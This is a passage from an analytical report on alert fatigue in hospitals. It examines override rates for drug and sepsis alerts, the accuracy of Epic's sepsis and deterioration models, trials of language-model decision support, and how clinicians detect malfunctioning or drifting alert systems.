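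The hospital then tested whether the number of alerts was to blame. On March 1, 2016, it turned off the least severe tier, which cut interruptive interaction alerts by half. Acceptance rose from 9.1 to 12.7 percent for the most severe alerts and from 6.9 to 9.2 percent for the middle tier. Both increases were statistically significant, but middle-tier acceptance recovered only about a tenth of what it had lost in the earlier switch.

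The researchers concluded that alert fatigue was real but that the design of the alerts mattered more. They pointed to three changes:

- The old system's three tiers ranged from hard stops to passive notices. In the new system, every tier interrupted the doctor, and only the color, icon and label differed.
- The old system showed the warning as soon as the doctor chose a drug. The new one waited until the doctor signed the orders, when changing the drug meant redoing work.
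- The new system let doctors override all the warnings with a single click instead of answering each one.

They considered the loss of distinct tiers the most important, mainly because of an earlier study of the old system. When the hospital first gave its tiers different designs, acceptance of middle-tier alerts rose from 10 to 29 percent. The switch to Epic removed those differences, and acceptance fell back to about its original level.

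The case against fatigue is weaker than it looks, however. Switching off the least severe tier halved interaction alerts but reduced total drug alerts only from about 35 to 28 per 100 orders, still three times the old level. If overall volume caused the fatigue, a drop of one fifth would probably not cure it. The researchers also note that doctors who have lost trust in a system may not regain it when the number of alerts falls. On the other hand, even the small rise in acceptance may not reflect recovery from fatigue. Doctors may have found the serious warnings easier to spot because fewer appeared in the window at signing.

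The study did not assess whether the alerts were correct, so the acceptance rates are not estimates of H. It also counted keeping both drugs and ordering a blood test as an override, even when that was the right response. These limits applied before and after the switch, so they are unlikely to explain such a large fall for identical drug pairs.

### Do clinicians respond more to severe alerts?

Clinicians who pay attention to alerts should accept severe ones more often than mild ones, if the severity labels are accurate. At Brigham and Women's, before the old system gave its tiers different designs, doctors accepted 34 percent of the most severe interaction alerts and 10 percent of those in the middle tier. In Epic, the figures were 8.4 and 7.5 percent. The smaller gap suggests that doctors had become worse at distinguishing more serious alerts from less serious ones, and not just less willing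 to accept alerts, although the two systems did not put the same drug pairs in each tier.

Doctors may respond more to the type of alert than to how dangerous the problem is. Van der Sijs, Mulder and van Gelder found that doctors at a large Dutch teaching hospital canceled the order after 20 percent of alerts about duplicate drugs, 11 percent of those about overdoses and 2 percent of those about interactions. A duplicate is easy to recognize and usually easy to remove, while an interaction often involves two drugs that the patient needs.

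A severe label also doesn't make an alert correct. AHRQ's primer cites overrides of most "critical" warnings as evidence that alert fatigue is common. But in the study by Van De Sijpe and colleagues, Leuven pharmacists wanted a change after only 3.2 percent of the "very severe" overrides they checked, so ignoring a label that is usually wrong could be good judgment.

Doctors also override severe alerts when doing so takes a deliberate step. At Hokkaido University Hospital in Japan, a doctor who wants to prescribe a contraindicated pair of drugs must contact a pharmacist for a password that changes every day. In *Physicians' responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides*, Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues (2015) analyzed a year of these alerts. The log contained 1,449 alerts, which the researchers reduced to 170 by merging repeats for the same doctor, patient and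 drugs. Doctors overrode 111 of the 170, or 65 percent.

Each of those 111 overrides required contact with a pharmacist, so inattention can't explain them. Doctors may have had good reasons. They went ahead with 35 of 43 orders that combined a statin with a fibrate, both of which lower blood fats. But they canceled 10 of 17 orders that combined an anti-diarrhea drug with iron, which the researchers considered a low-risk pair. Doctors may have canceled when a drug was easy to do without, even if the danger was small. The researchers found no recorded harm from the overridden combinations in up to 28 months of follow-up. However, they did not judge whether each override was appropriate, and 111 cases are too few to rule out a rare injury.

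### The 2013 antibiotic overdose in San Francisco

In one well-documented case, a doctor dismissed a correct alert. HealthLeaders' *How medical tech gave a patient a massive overdose* (2015) describes a 16-year-old with a rare genetic disease who was in the children's hospital of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) for a routine colonoscopy in July 2013. He took Septra, a common antibiotic, to prevent infections, and his usual dose was one 160-milligram tablet twice a day.

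Robert Wachter, a UCSF physician, investigated the case for his book *The Digital Doctor*, which the blog Isegoria excerpts. Hospital policy required doctors to order drugs by body weight for children under 40 kilograms, and the patient weighed 38.6. The resident ordered 5 milligrams per kilogram, which the computer converted to 193 milligrams. Because that dose differed from the 160-milligram tablet by more than 5 percent, another policy required the pharmacist to ask her to re-enter the order as 160 milligrams.

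She typed "160", but the software had set the unit to milligrams per kilogram, so the order became 6,176 milligrams (160 × 38.6), or about 38½ tablets. An alert warned her of the overdose. Wachter, as quoted by EyeWorld (2017), writes that she took it for "yet another annoying one with no clinical significance" and clicked out of it.

The signed order went back to the pharmacy, where a robot dispensed the tablets. The nurse had only ever given the drug as a liquid or intravenously. According to GBH's *When Technology and Patient Care Collide* (2016), she later told Wachter she had thought the boy was a good kid for taking so many pills. He had a major seizure and stopped breathing, but survived.

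The hospital's own investigation found causes beyond the advice to ignore alerts, which the AHRQ primer emphasizes. *The downsides of automating health care* (Skeptical Scalpel, 2015), by a pseudonymous surgeon, lists alert fatigue, an overly complex ordering program, a nurse working on an unfamiliar floor, a busy satellite pharmacy and a culture that may have discouraged questions.

The resident also had a specific reason to think the alert was wrong, because she believed she had just ordered a single tablet. The Rotterdam residents faced an even larger overdose of digoxin and all caught it, but the error was in the instructions they had been given. Doctors may find it easier to see an error in someone else's order than to believe they have just made one themselves, though an alert is most useful in the second case.

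CRICO's *Overriding drug alerts results in patient death* describes a cardiology resident who prescribed amiodarone to a patient taking dofetilide, another heart-rhythm drug, and overrode an alert that the two should not be combined. The resident then overrode alerts about two anti-nausea drugs that were also contraindicated with dofetilide. The resident had discussed the amiodarone with a supervisor, who did not recall hearing that the patient was taking dofetilide.

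Neither case shows how often this happens. AHRQ notes that few studies have counted the injuries related to alert fatigue.

### Is the poor response a loss?

Clinicians fail to act on many correct alerts. In the two studies where someone judged both the alerts and the responses, clinicians acted on only about half of the correct ones, and they may have acted on a far smaller share for the most severe interactions in Massachusetts. The evidence that overriding false alerts caused this is much weaker, although some papers treat this cause as established. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, for example, describes false alerts as leading to habitual overriding, which causes clinicians to overlook true alerts.

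That sequence is plausible and fits both the captopril errors and the small recovery at Brigham and Women's. But none of these studies measured H in the same clinicians before and after they had seen many false alerts. The low figures could also come from gaps in knowledge, badly designed alerts or disagreement with the reviewers about what was correct. Ray and colleagues' proposed measure of fatigue would not settle the question, because it does not track responses to correct alerts separately.

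Tracking those responses would require reviewing thousands of alerts. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in H from 60 to 45 percent, researchers would need about 170 correct alerts from each period. At a PPV of 8.3 percent, they would have to review roughly 2,000 alerts per period to find that many, or about 4,000 in total, more than ten times as many as the Seoul reviewers checked.

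## Are alerts from predictive models dismissed in the same way?

Most alerts discussed so far come from fixed rules and identify a specific problem, such as two drugs that interact. An alert from a risk model indicates only that the patient resembles others who later became ill.

Dismissals of such alerts are also harder to count. Many hospitals deliver the alerts as a page to someone's phone or a score on a patient list, so there may be no "override" button and therefore no override rate. Researchers instead look at whether someone assessed the patient, ordered a test or called for help.

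### What is different about a risk score?

Suppose a nurse gets a sepsis alert because a patient's score on the Epic model has risen from 20 to 38. She can't look up what 38 means, and she may not be able to find out what raised it, because the score combines dozens of features of the record. A common proposal is to explain more to clinicians about how the model works. Mingels and Penders (2026) reanalyzed interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands and found that the clinicians cared less about such explanations than the experts did, and mainly wanted to know what to do with the output. Clinicians may behave differently on a ward than they say in interviews.

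A sepsis alert is also a forecast, so a doctor who examines the patient and finds nothing wrong may be correct at the time, even if the patient develops sepsis hours later. Tuttle and colleagues studied hospitals near Boston and found that half of the cases the model caught met the criteria for sepsis within two hours of the alert. Wong and colleagues also tested the model and found that the median time between the alert and sepsis ranged from about two hours in one health system to ten in another.

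Treatment can change whether an alert counts as correct. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis if the record showed organ dysfunction along with a body fluid culture and at least two doses of antibiotics. If a doctor responds to an alert early enough to prevent organ dysfunction, the alert counts as false, although it may have saved the patient. A false alert can also count as correct. If a patient's kidneys are failing because of heart disease and an alert prompts the doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, the record may then meet the definition of sepsis.

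Wong and colleagues acknowledge this second problem. They found that sepsis rates did not change when hospitals switched to the new version of the model, which is somewhat reassuring. But all four health systems were already using alerts from the old version, so any effect of alerts on diagnosis could have predated the switch.

Finally, the alert may tell clinicians something they already suspect. HealthITAnalytics reports that the accuracy of Epic's first sepsis model was about 53 percent, where 50 percent is chance, when researchers used data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. Jenna Wiens, a University of Michigan computer scientist who worked on the study, suspected that the model was partly picking up clinicians' own suspicion of sepsis from the record. A doctor who has already sent the cultures and started antibiotics can dismiss a correct alert without harming anyone, but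 the dismissal still lowers H, the share of correct alerts that clinicians accept.

### How a threshold sets the number of patients to examine

The number of patients someone has to examine to find one true case is 1 divided by the PPV. It depends on how common the condition is and on two properties of the model at the chosen threshold:

patients examined per true case = 1 + (patients without sepsis ÷ patients with sepsis) × (false positive rate ÷ sensitivity)

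The false positive rate is the share of patients without sepsis who set off the alert. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran the second version of the Epic model silently for almost six months at the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham, in Massachusetts, and reported the results in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. Of 198,494 hospital visits, 5,832 involved sepsis, or 33 visits without sepsis for each one with it. At a threshold of 9, the model caught 82.4 percent of cases and had a false positive rate of 19.3 percent. The formula gives 1 + 33 × (19.3 ÷ 82.4), or about 8.7 patients flagged per true case, which matches the published figure.

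These figures also imply that about 42,000 visits would have set off an alert, or roughly 250 a day across the nine hospitals. If a nurse needed ten minutes to assess each patient, the alerts would take about 42 hours of nursing time a day.

Raising the alert threshold means clinicians examine fewer patients per true case, but more cases are missed. CAP Today's *Using predictive analytics to gauge sepsis risk* (2019) quotes Epic's own figures for its early model, which had a PPV of 16 percent at a threshold of 4 percent and 50 percent at a threshold of 40 percent. Clinicians would examine about six patients per true case at the lower threshold and two at the higher.

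The right threshold depends partly on who receives the alert. When researchers criticized Epic's first sepsis model in 2021, Epic replied that the researchers had chosen a low threshold. According to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company argued that a low threshold suits a rapid response team, the critical care staff who go to the bedside of patients who are getting worse. It recommended a higher threshold for attending physicians and nurses, who have other work to do.

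Even within one hospital, a single threshold can produce very different workloads. At the threshold of 25 that Tuttle and colleagues used, the model flagged about 35 percent of hospital stays by patients over 69 and about 1 percent of those by patients under 34. A nurse on a geriatric ward would get far more alerts than a nurse caring for young adults, and a smaller share of those alerts would be correct (13.7 percent compared with 22.9 percent).

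The number of false alerts also depends on how the hospital defines sepsis. Dutta and colleagues compared three common definitions. They found that 2.9 percent of visits met the definition most often used in research, but only 1.2 percent met the one US hospitals use to report the quality of their care. A doctor and a reviewer using different definitions could disagree about whether an alert was correct even if they agree on every fact about the patient.

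### Epic's sepsis model before and after its revision

Researchers at the University of Michigan published the best-known evaluation of the first version in 2021. It covered 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. At a threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays (18 percent), including 843 with sepsis, so its PPV was about 12 percent. It missed the other 1,709, or 67 percent of the sepsis cases.

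The model was even less useful for catching cases that doctors had overlooked. Only 183 of the flagged patients had sepsis and had not received antibiotics in time, so staff would have had to examine about 38 flagged patients to find one such case. A clinician who ignored every alert would have missed few cases that the hospital wasn't already treating, although those are the cases alerts are meant to catch.

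*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found no better timing in two county emergency departments. The model caught 14.7 percent of cases within a six-hour window, with a positive predictive value of 7.6 percent. The median warning time was zero minutes, so about half of the alerts came no earlier than the sepsis.

Epic released the second version in 2022. It uses a different kind of model, and hospitals can train it on their own patients' data. The table compares evaluations of the two versions.

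| Hospitals | Version | Threshold | Sepsis cases caught | PPV | Patients examined per true case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan, 2018–2019 | First | 6 | 33% | 12% | 8 |
| Four US health systems, 2023–2025 | Second | 14–37 | 60% | 13–26% | 4–8 |
| Three hospitals near Boston, 2024 | Second | 25 | 62% | 14.5% | 7 |
| Mass General Brigham, 2024 | Second | 9 | 82% | 11.4% | 9 |

The second version catches far more cases, but the share of flagged patients who have sepsis is often about as low as before. Comparisons between rows are rough because the studies define sepsis differently. Wong and colleagues ran both versions on the same patients, which makes their comparison fairer. With each version set to catch 60 percent of cases, the old model's PPV was only 7 to 14 percent, and the new one roughly halved the number of patients to examine.

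Those figures count each patient once. When Wong and colleagues counted every high score separately, staff would have had to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours.

The new version also seems to depend less on what clinicians already suspect. For the cases it caught, its first alert came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before anyone ordered antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test (a blood test doctors often use when they suspect sepsis). But some dependence may remain. Dutta and colleagues found that the model gave a higher score to a patient with sepsis than to one without it 89 percent of the time, but 75 percent of the time when they used only scores from before the first lactate order.

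These evaluations show how many false alarms clinicians would face, but not how clinicians responded to the alerts. In two of the studies of the second version, no clinician saw the scores. Research on other sepsis systems suggests that frequent false alarms don't always lead most clinicians to stop responding.

### TREWS: most alerts examined, most not confirmed

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), a sepsis model developed at Johns Hopkins University, prompts the clinician to record whether the patient seems to have sepsis. Henry, Adams and colleagues (2022) studied two years of its use at five hospitals in *Factors driving provider adoption of the TREWS machine learning-based early warning system*. The system flagged 82 percent of 9,805 sepsis cases. A physician or other senior clinician evaluated 89 percent of all alerts and confirmed 38 percent of those evaluated.

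Clinicians assessed 89 percent of alerts and confirmed 38 percent of those, or about 34 percent of all alerts. If a hospital counted the rest as overridden, the override rate would be 66 percent, slightly higher than the rate for drug interactions in the Boston-area practices that Slight and colleagues studied. That rate alone would make the system look far more neglected than it was, because it would include alerts that clinicians assessed but did not confirm.

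When a clinician confirmed an alert within three hours, patients with sepsis had their first antibiotic order 1.85 hours sooner than those whose alerts went unconfirmed, after adjustment for how sick the patients were. The alert itself may have saved less time than this, because clinicians probably confirm obvious cases quickly and would treat those patients quickly without an alert. Recording an assessment also doesn't prove that someone thought carefully about the patient.

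Clinicians who had dealt with a TREWS alert before were more likely to respond to the next one, whereas desensitization would have made them less likely to. They may have learned to find the system useful, or those who liked it from the start may have kept using it. Emergency department clinicians also responded more than others, although emergency doctors in the Korean study described earlier overrode far more drug alerts than their colleagues on the wards. Looking for sepsis is a normal part of emergency work, whereas a drug alert interrupts a decision the doctor has already made.

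### SCREEN: a randomized trial in Saudi Arabia

The best evidence that sepsis alerts can change care comes from the SCREEN trial, which tested a fixed rule. The alert fired when a patient had at least two of three signs that a nurse could check at the bedside: fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state.

*Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* (Arabi and colleagues, 2024) tested a sepsis alert on 45 wards in five Saudi hospitals, with 60,055 patients. The software ran silently on every ward at first. The researchers then made the alerts visible on a few wards at a time, in random order, until all had them. This stepped-wedge design let them compare patients who met the alert criteria when staff could see the alert with those who met them when staff could not.

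Patients in the alert group were about 30 percent more likely to have a lactate test within 12 hours of an alert and about twice as likely to have an order for intravenous fluids. Their risk of dying in the hospital within 90 days was 15 percent lower after adjustment (relative risk 0.85, 95 percent confidence interval 0.77 to 0.93). However, emergency calls for cardiac or respiratory arrest became more common.

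In a stepped-wedge trial, more of the patients with alerts come from later months, so the result depends on how well the researchers adjust for changes over time. The COVID-19 pandemic made that difficult here, since the trial ran from 2019 to 2021. Still, the silent alerts gave SCREEN a comparison that studies of override rates lack. Staff did more for flagged patients when they could see the alerts, so they did not ignore every alert.

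### Alerts that go straight to a response team

Some hospitals send the alert to people whose main job is to assess patients who may be getting worse. RWJBarnabas Health (2026), a New Jersey hospital group, describes a study of this approach by Nahass, Hanna and colleagues in *NEJM AI*. The group used the Epic Deterioration Index, a model that estimates a hospital patient's risk of serious decline. The study covered 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 hospitals.

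*RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams* (Pennic, 2026) describes how the model uses 31 variables to recalculate the score every 15 minutes. When the score passes 60, the software sends a notification to the rapid response team's phones, unless a rule suppresses it, for example because the patient is already receiving intensive care. *RWJBarnabas sees 15% drop in mortality with Epic predictive tool* (Becker's Hospital Review) reports that a committee first adjusted the system because it was too sensitive, then chose to send alerts to the response team rather than the attending physician or the bedside nurse.

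After the change, the team was activated in 37.5 percent of high-risk stays, up from 25.3 percent. Transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly. The death rate among high-risk patients fell from 23.1 to 18.6 percent.

Even with automatic notifications, more than 60 percent of high-risk stays had no activation. This is not a dismissal rate, because the software suppressed some notifications and the team may have judged that other patients did not need a visit. The increase suggests that the notifications, or something introduced with them, led to more bedside assessments.

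The effect on deaths is less certain. The study compared patients before and after a change, which can't prove that the notifications helped, although Pennic writes that it did. The odds of death fell by 24 percent in the raw figures and by 18 percent after the researchers adjusted for patients' risk, so some of the raw difference came from a change in the patients. The adjustment may have missed other changes in the patients. For instance, if nurses who knew about the score began to check vital signs more often, the model could have picked up more brief, harmless changes and placed healthier people in the high-risk group. The hospitals also trained staff and added alerts in the record, and the health system attributes the benefit to the whole program.

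*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* covers 9,938 patients on four general medicine units at one academic hospital, where an alert from the same Epic model prompted nurses and physicians to assess the patient together. It handles the comparison problem differently, using a regression discontinuity design to compare patients whose scores were just above the alert threshold with those just below it. These patients should be almost equally sick, so a sudden difference in outcomes at the threshold probably comes from the alert. The combined rate of rapid response calls, transfers to intensive care and cardiac arrests was 10.4 percentage points lower among patients just above the threshold. The result may not apply to patients with much higher scores, who may be too sick for an early assessment to help as much.

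Rapid response calls have opposite meanings in the two studies. In New Jersey, more calls meant staff were responding to the alerts. In the other study, fewer calls meant nurses and doctors had dealt with the problem early enough to avoid an emergency. A hospital that wants to measure the response to a predictive alert has to decide in advance what counts as a good response.

A randomized trial also found a large benefit from a model built on nurses' notes. NEJM Journal Watch reports that the trial covered 74 hospital units and about 60,000 admissions. In-hospital mortality was 0.55 percent on units with the warning system and 0.95 percent on the others, or one fewer death for every 250 patients. Nurses may write more, or at different times, when they are worried about a patient. If so, the model's alerts would reflect that worry. A weakness of Epic's first sepsis model was that it alerted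 doctors to what they already suspected, but an alert based on a nurse's worry could be useful when the doctor doesn't yet know about it.

### Decision support built on language models

Large language models can process the free text of a patient's record and generate comments on a diagnosis or treatment plan in ordinary sentences. The clinician then gets a reason as well as a score, but still has to read the comments.

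*Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) summarizes a 2026 *Nature Medicine* trial of SHAKED, a tool that combines several language models, in a busy emergency department. For four weeks, doctors in one unit could use the tool while a parallel unit worked as usual, with 1,138 patients in total. Reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate, but use fell from 68 to 30 percent over the study. The odds that a doctor would open the tool fell by 28 percent with each additional hour on shift.

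At that hourly rate of decline, a doctor with a 60 percent chance of opening the tool at the start of a shift would have about a 29 percent chance after four hours and a 10 percent chance after eight.

Tiredness within a shift, which Yesil blames for the falling use, doesn't explain a decline over four weeks, because each new shift starts with a rested doctor. The longer decline looks more like the novelty wearing off, or doctors learning when the tool was worth opening. The odds of doctors using it were about three times as high for radiology consultations, so they had not simply given up on it. Doctors may also have opened it less often toward the end of a shift because they were finishing work on patients they had already assessed.

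If the reviewers were right, low accuracy can't explain why doctors used SHAKED less over time. But doctors may already know what an appropriate suggestion contains, and the study found no measurable effect on how long patients stayed. Doctors also had to choose to open SHAKED, whereas an alert appears by itself. The decline in use is therefore evidence about their willingness to seek advice, which may fall faster or slower than their willingness to respond to an alert.

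Clinicians in Kenya responded more over time to a tool that appeared automatically. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) covers 39,849 visits at 15 Nairobi clinics run by Penda Health. OpenAI, whose model the tool uses, took part in the research. The tool, AI Consult, checks the clinician's notes in the background at several points in the visit and returns a green, yellow or red result. Green means no concern, and yellow means there is advice the clinician can choose to read. Red means a possible safety problem that the clinician has to look at before going on, though the clinician still decides what to do.

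The researchers tracked the share of visits that ended with a red warning unresolved. Early on, it was about 35 to 40 percent, whether or not clinicians could see the warnings. It later fell to about 20 percent among clinicians who could see them and stayed near 40 percent among those who could not. The share of visits that triggered any red warning also fell among clinicians with the tool, from about 45 to 35 percent. These clinicians seem to have learned to avoid some of the problems before the tool flagged them.

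A clinician can clear a red warning by changing the notes without changing the care, so this measure alone could be misleading. But independent physicians who reviewed a sample of visits also found 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. Patients' own reports of whether they felt better did not differ significantly between the groups.

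The improvement came from both the software and Penda's efforts to encourage its use. Penda had colleagues coach clinicians in using the tool, measured how each clinician responded and rewarded good use. Without those efforts, clinicians might have become less responsive, as they did with SHAKED.

### Which predictive alerts get a response?

Clinicians don't seem to dismiss predictive alerts in one typical way. They left about two thirds of TREWS alerts unconfirmed, within the usual range for drug alerts. But they evaluated most of those TREWS alerts first, whereas there is often no sign that anyone looked at a drug alert.

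A more accurate model does not guarantee a better response. SHAKED gave suitable advice almost every time, but doctors still stopped opening it. The Deterioration Index did worse than other early warning tools in a comparison reported in Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic deterioration index falls short*, yet two of the more encouraging studies used it. In both, the hospital had decided in advance who would assess a flagged patient.

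That arrangement is the most consistent difference between the systems clinicians responded to and an ordinary pop-up. TREWS prompted clinicians for an assessment, the New Jersey hospitals notified a team whose job is to assess patients, and nurses and doctors on the four medicine units assessed patients together. In each case, a false alarm takes some time at the bedside, but nobody has to undo a decision. To follow a drug alert, a doctor usually has to reverse an order made a few seconds earlier.

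The evidence for this explanation is moderate, because no study changed one feature at a time. A hospital that sets up a response team workflow also tends to train its staff, adjust the threshold and check the results, and its leaders probably care more about the alert. Hospitals where clinicians ignored a new model are also less likely to publish a study of it.

Grading alerts by strength may also help, as Penda's three colors did, because it gives clinicians a reason to take some warnings more seriously than others. This works only if the strongest alerts are right more often, and *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting* (Hauskrecht, Batal and colleagues, 2012) found that they can be. The software learned from past heart surgery patients how likely doctors were to give a certain drug or order a certain test for a patient in a given condition. It scored each new decision as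 1 minus that probability, so a decision that doctors almost never made for similar patients scored close to 1. A decision triggered an alert only if it looked unusual two days in a row. Critical care experts reviewed 222 of the alerts and judged between 25 and 66 percent of them useful, depending on the group, with the highest share among the strongest scores. The study shows that a score can separate useful alerts from the rest, but the experts were reading old records with no patients waiting, so it can't show that busy doctors would respond to the difference.

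## Would clinicians who routinely override notice that a model had drifted?

Many clinicians already dismiss most of the alerts they receive, so they may not notice if a model drifts, or becomes less accurate after its launch. This is true even though they seem well placed to do so, because they see the patients as well as the alerts.

### Three ways a sepsis model can get worse

Suppose a model sends ten doctors a total of 100 sepsis alerts a month, of which 10 are correct. Fifteen of their patients develop sepsis each month, so the model misses 5. The table compares the model before drift with the same model in three scenarios where it has become worse. The last column gives the override rate of a doctor who accepts every correct alert and overrides every false one.

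| | Alerts | Correct | False | Sepsis with no alert | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before drift | 100 | 10 | 90 | 5 | 90.0% |
| More false alarms | 145 | 10 | 135 | 5 | 93.1% |
| More missed cases | 95 | 5 | 90 | 10 | 94.7% |
| Alerts on the wrong patients | 100 | 5 | 95 | 10 | 95.0% |

False alarms might increase because new bedside monitors read breathing rates slightly high, which pushes more healthy patients over the threshold. Each doctor would then get 13 or 14 false alarms a month instead of 9, or about one extra a week. The extra alerts would look like the ones doctors already dismiss. The higher number might not seem odd either, because if alerts arrive at random, a doctor who averages ten a month will get 14 or more in about one month out of seven anyway.

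The model might miss more cases of sepsis because the laboratory changes the code for a blood test and the model stops receiving the results. Five more patients a month would then develop sepsis without an alert. Doctors would have nothing to override for these patients, and they would get slightly fewer interruptions than before. A doctor treating one of them could ask why the model gave no warning, but she has little reason to check for an alert once she has recognized sepsis herself, and the model was already missing a third of cases before the change.

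Alerts might move to the wrong patients if one ward stops recording a vital sign that the model relies on while another starts recording it more often. The total stays at 100, so a doctor or manager who watches only the number of alerts would see no change. Each doctor would get a correct alert every two months instead of every month.

A doctor who dismisses everything has an override rate of 100 percent in all four rows.

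### Could an attentive doctor tell?

If one of the ten doctors read every alert, found out what happened to every patient and remembered it all, she would still see no correct alerts in about 35 percent of months before any drift. If the share of correct alerts fell from 10 to 5 percent, that figure would rise to about 60 percent. A single month without a correct alert would therefore be weak evidence of drift. She would need about 180 alerts, or a year and a half's worth, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the fall with a standard statistical test.

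Real doctors don't keep such records. Routine overriding may matter less here than it first appears, because even a doctor who considers every alert carefully sees too few to notice drift. The ten doctors together receive 180 alerts in less than two months, but someone would have to combine their results.

Overriding could still make things worse, since a doctor who dismisses alerts unread learns nothing from the few she gets. To test this, researchers could give two groups of clinicians alerts of different quality for several weeks, then make the model equally inaccurate for both and see which group reported the problem sooner. None of the studies discussed here did that, and the nearest evidence concerns fixed rules that malfunctioned.

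### Four broken rules at Brigham and Women's Hospital

*Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* covers four failures at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, including the amiodarone case described earlier. The researchers used each rule's record before and after the failure to estimate how many alerts it should have produced.

| Alert | Cause | Estimated effect | Duration | How it came to light |
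|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid test for patients on amiodarone | Another system changed the drug's code | 9,774 missing alerts | More than three years | A researcher's demonstration |
| Lead test for two-year-olds | Someone edited the rule, apparently by accident | 176,708 missing alerts | 850 days | Researchers' graphs of alert numbers |
| Reminders of all kinds | A software upgrade | 859,182 extra alerts | A few days | Users' reports |
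| Aspirin or a similar drug for heart disease | An outside drug-classification service failed | 69,592 extra alerts | 19 days | Users' reports |

Users almost immediately reported both failures that produced extra alerts, but user reports did not uncover either of the failures that removed alerts.

The amiodarone alert failed so gradually that a clinician could hardly have noticed. The drug's code changed in November 2009, but patients already taking amiodarone kept the old code in their records, and their reminders continued. Only patients who started the drug later were affected, and their reminders were not due until they had taken it for a year, so none were missing during the first year. After that, the number of reminders fell slowly as patients with the old code stopped the drug and patients with the new code replaced them.

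Over the whole period, the alert fired 23,519 times, about 70 percent of the expected number, so clinicians were still seeing it regularly. In February 2013, one of the researchers tried to show the alert to outsiders comparing record systems, and it failed to appear for several test patients. Staff fixed the alert the next day.

The lead-test alert for two-year-olds stopped completely, which should have been easier to spot. Massachusetts law requires regular lead tests for children, and similar alerts for children aged one, three and four kept working. Someone had added conditions about sex and smoking status to its rule without specifying which values should count, so no child could meet them, and about 208 alerts a day did not fire. Someone later removed the conditions, again without recording the change. The alert had been working again for some time when the researchers found the gap,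 and they found it only because the amiodarone case had led them to graph all 201 active alerts.

Repeat alerts inflate these numbers, so fewer patients missed a reminder than they suggest.

The two failures that users reported were hard to miss. After the software upgrade, the system produced more than three times as many reminders as expected. The record of a healthy two-month-old boy contained suggestions for a mammogram, a Pap smear and a cholesterol test. In the other failure, the alert about heart disease fired almost four times as often as it should have, including for patients already taking aspirin, an error a doctor can see from the medication list.

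False alarms from a drifting model are usually less obvious. A patient with a fast pulse who turns out not to have sepsis could also have set off a false alert before the model drifted, so a doctor can't tell from any single alert that the model has changed. The increase in false alerts may also be much smaller than threefold.

The researchers also surveyed 29 chief medical information officers, the doctors who oversee clinical software at US hospitals and health systems. Twenty-seven said their organization had experienced at least one malfunction, and 24 said users' reports had revealed malfunctions. Only nine mentioned ongoing testing, and six mentioned reports on how the alerts were performing. Eighteen were not very or not at all confident that their procedures would prevent malfunctions or catch them before they reached users. The respondents were volunteers from a mailing list, so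 their answers may not be typical.

### Who discovers broken alerts?

Wright, Ai and colleagues (2018), in *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions*, classified 68 malfunctions from 14 US sites. The table shows how people discovered them.

| How people discovered it | Malfunctions |
|---|---|
| Report from a user | 37 |
| Review of how often alerts fired | 17 |
| Review of reasons for overriding | 5 |
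| Testing | 5 |
| Review of the data that rules use | 2 |
| Demonstration of the system | 1 |
| Investigation of another error | 1 |

Users discovered more malfunctions than all the other methods combined. Some reports came from clinicians with a special role in the software, but most seemed to come spontaneously from ordinary users, who called the help desk, filed a safety report or contacted the people who maintain the alerts. Users complained, for example, that a mammogram reminder was appearing for men and young children, which they would not have noticed without reading it. These reports are the best evidence against the idea that clinicians who override most alerts have stopped looking at them.

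However, the researchers' method favored malfunctions that users had noticed. Most cases came from 92 interviews at five organizations, in which staff described malfunctions they had encountered, so failures that nobody had discovered could not come up. To look for unknown failures, the researchers also examined how often alerts fired at four organizations, and found several. A wider search would probably have lowered the share that users had noticed.

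Users were also much more likely to report alerts that should not have fired than alerts that were missing. In 33 of the 68 cases the alert fired when it shouldn't have, and in 18 it failed to fire when it should have. At one hospital, an outside service that checks whether scans are appropriate stopped sending its results for four days. The alert, which had appeared more than 1,000 times a day, stopped appearing. No one complained, and an automated monitor caught the failure.

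Doctors may have stayed silent because they normally assume that a scan is appropriate if they order it and get no warning. They would have had little reason to call the help desk, whether they found the warnings useful or dismissed every one.

People at other hospitals have also discovered missing alerts by chance. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes an alert that suggested treatment for smokers who were not taking a drug to help them quit. One of these drugs, varenicline, later became available as a nasal spray for dry eyes. The software counted the spray as a stop-smoking treatment, so smokers who used it for their eyes no longer set off the alert. One of the researchers discovered the problem after seeing a Facebook advertisement for the spray. Comments that clinicians typed while overriding a false alert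 revealed three of the other eight malfunctions in the paper, so clinicians can override an alert and still notice that it is faulty.

More than half of the 68 rules had been faulty since their launch. The other 31 worked at first and failed later, as a drifting model does. Wright, Ai and colleagues say that such failures may be harder to detect, and that they often took a long time to find and fix.

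Clinicians may also notice a problem without the people responsible for the system learning about it. The 2016 study found that users often knew about malfunctions at Brigham and Women's while software developers and safety leaders mostly did not. A doctor can solve the immediate problem by overriding the alert in a second, while reporting it takes longer and mainly helps other people. Counts of user reports may therefore underestimate how much clinicians notice.

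### The surge in sepsis alerts in early 2020

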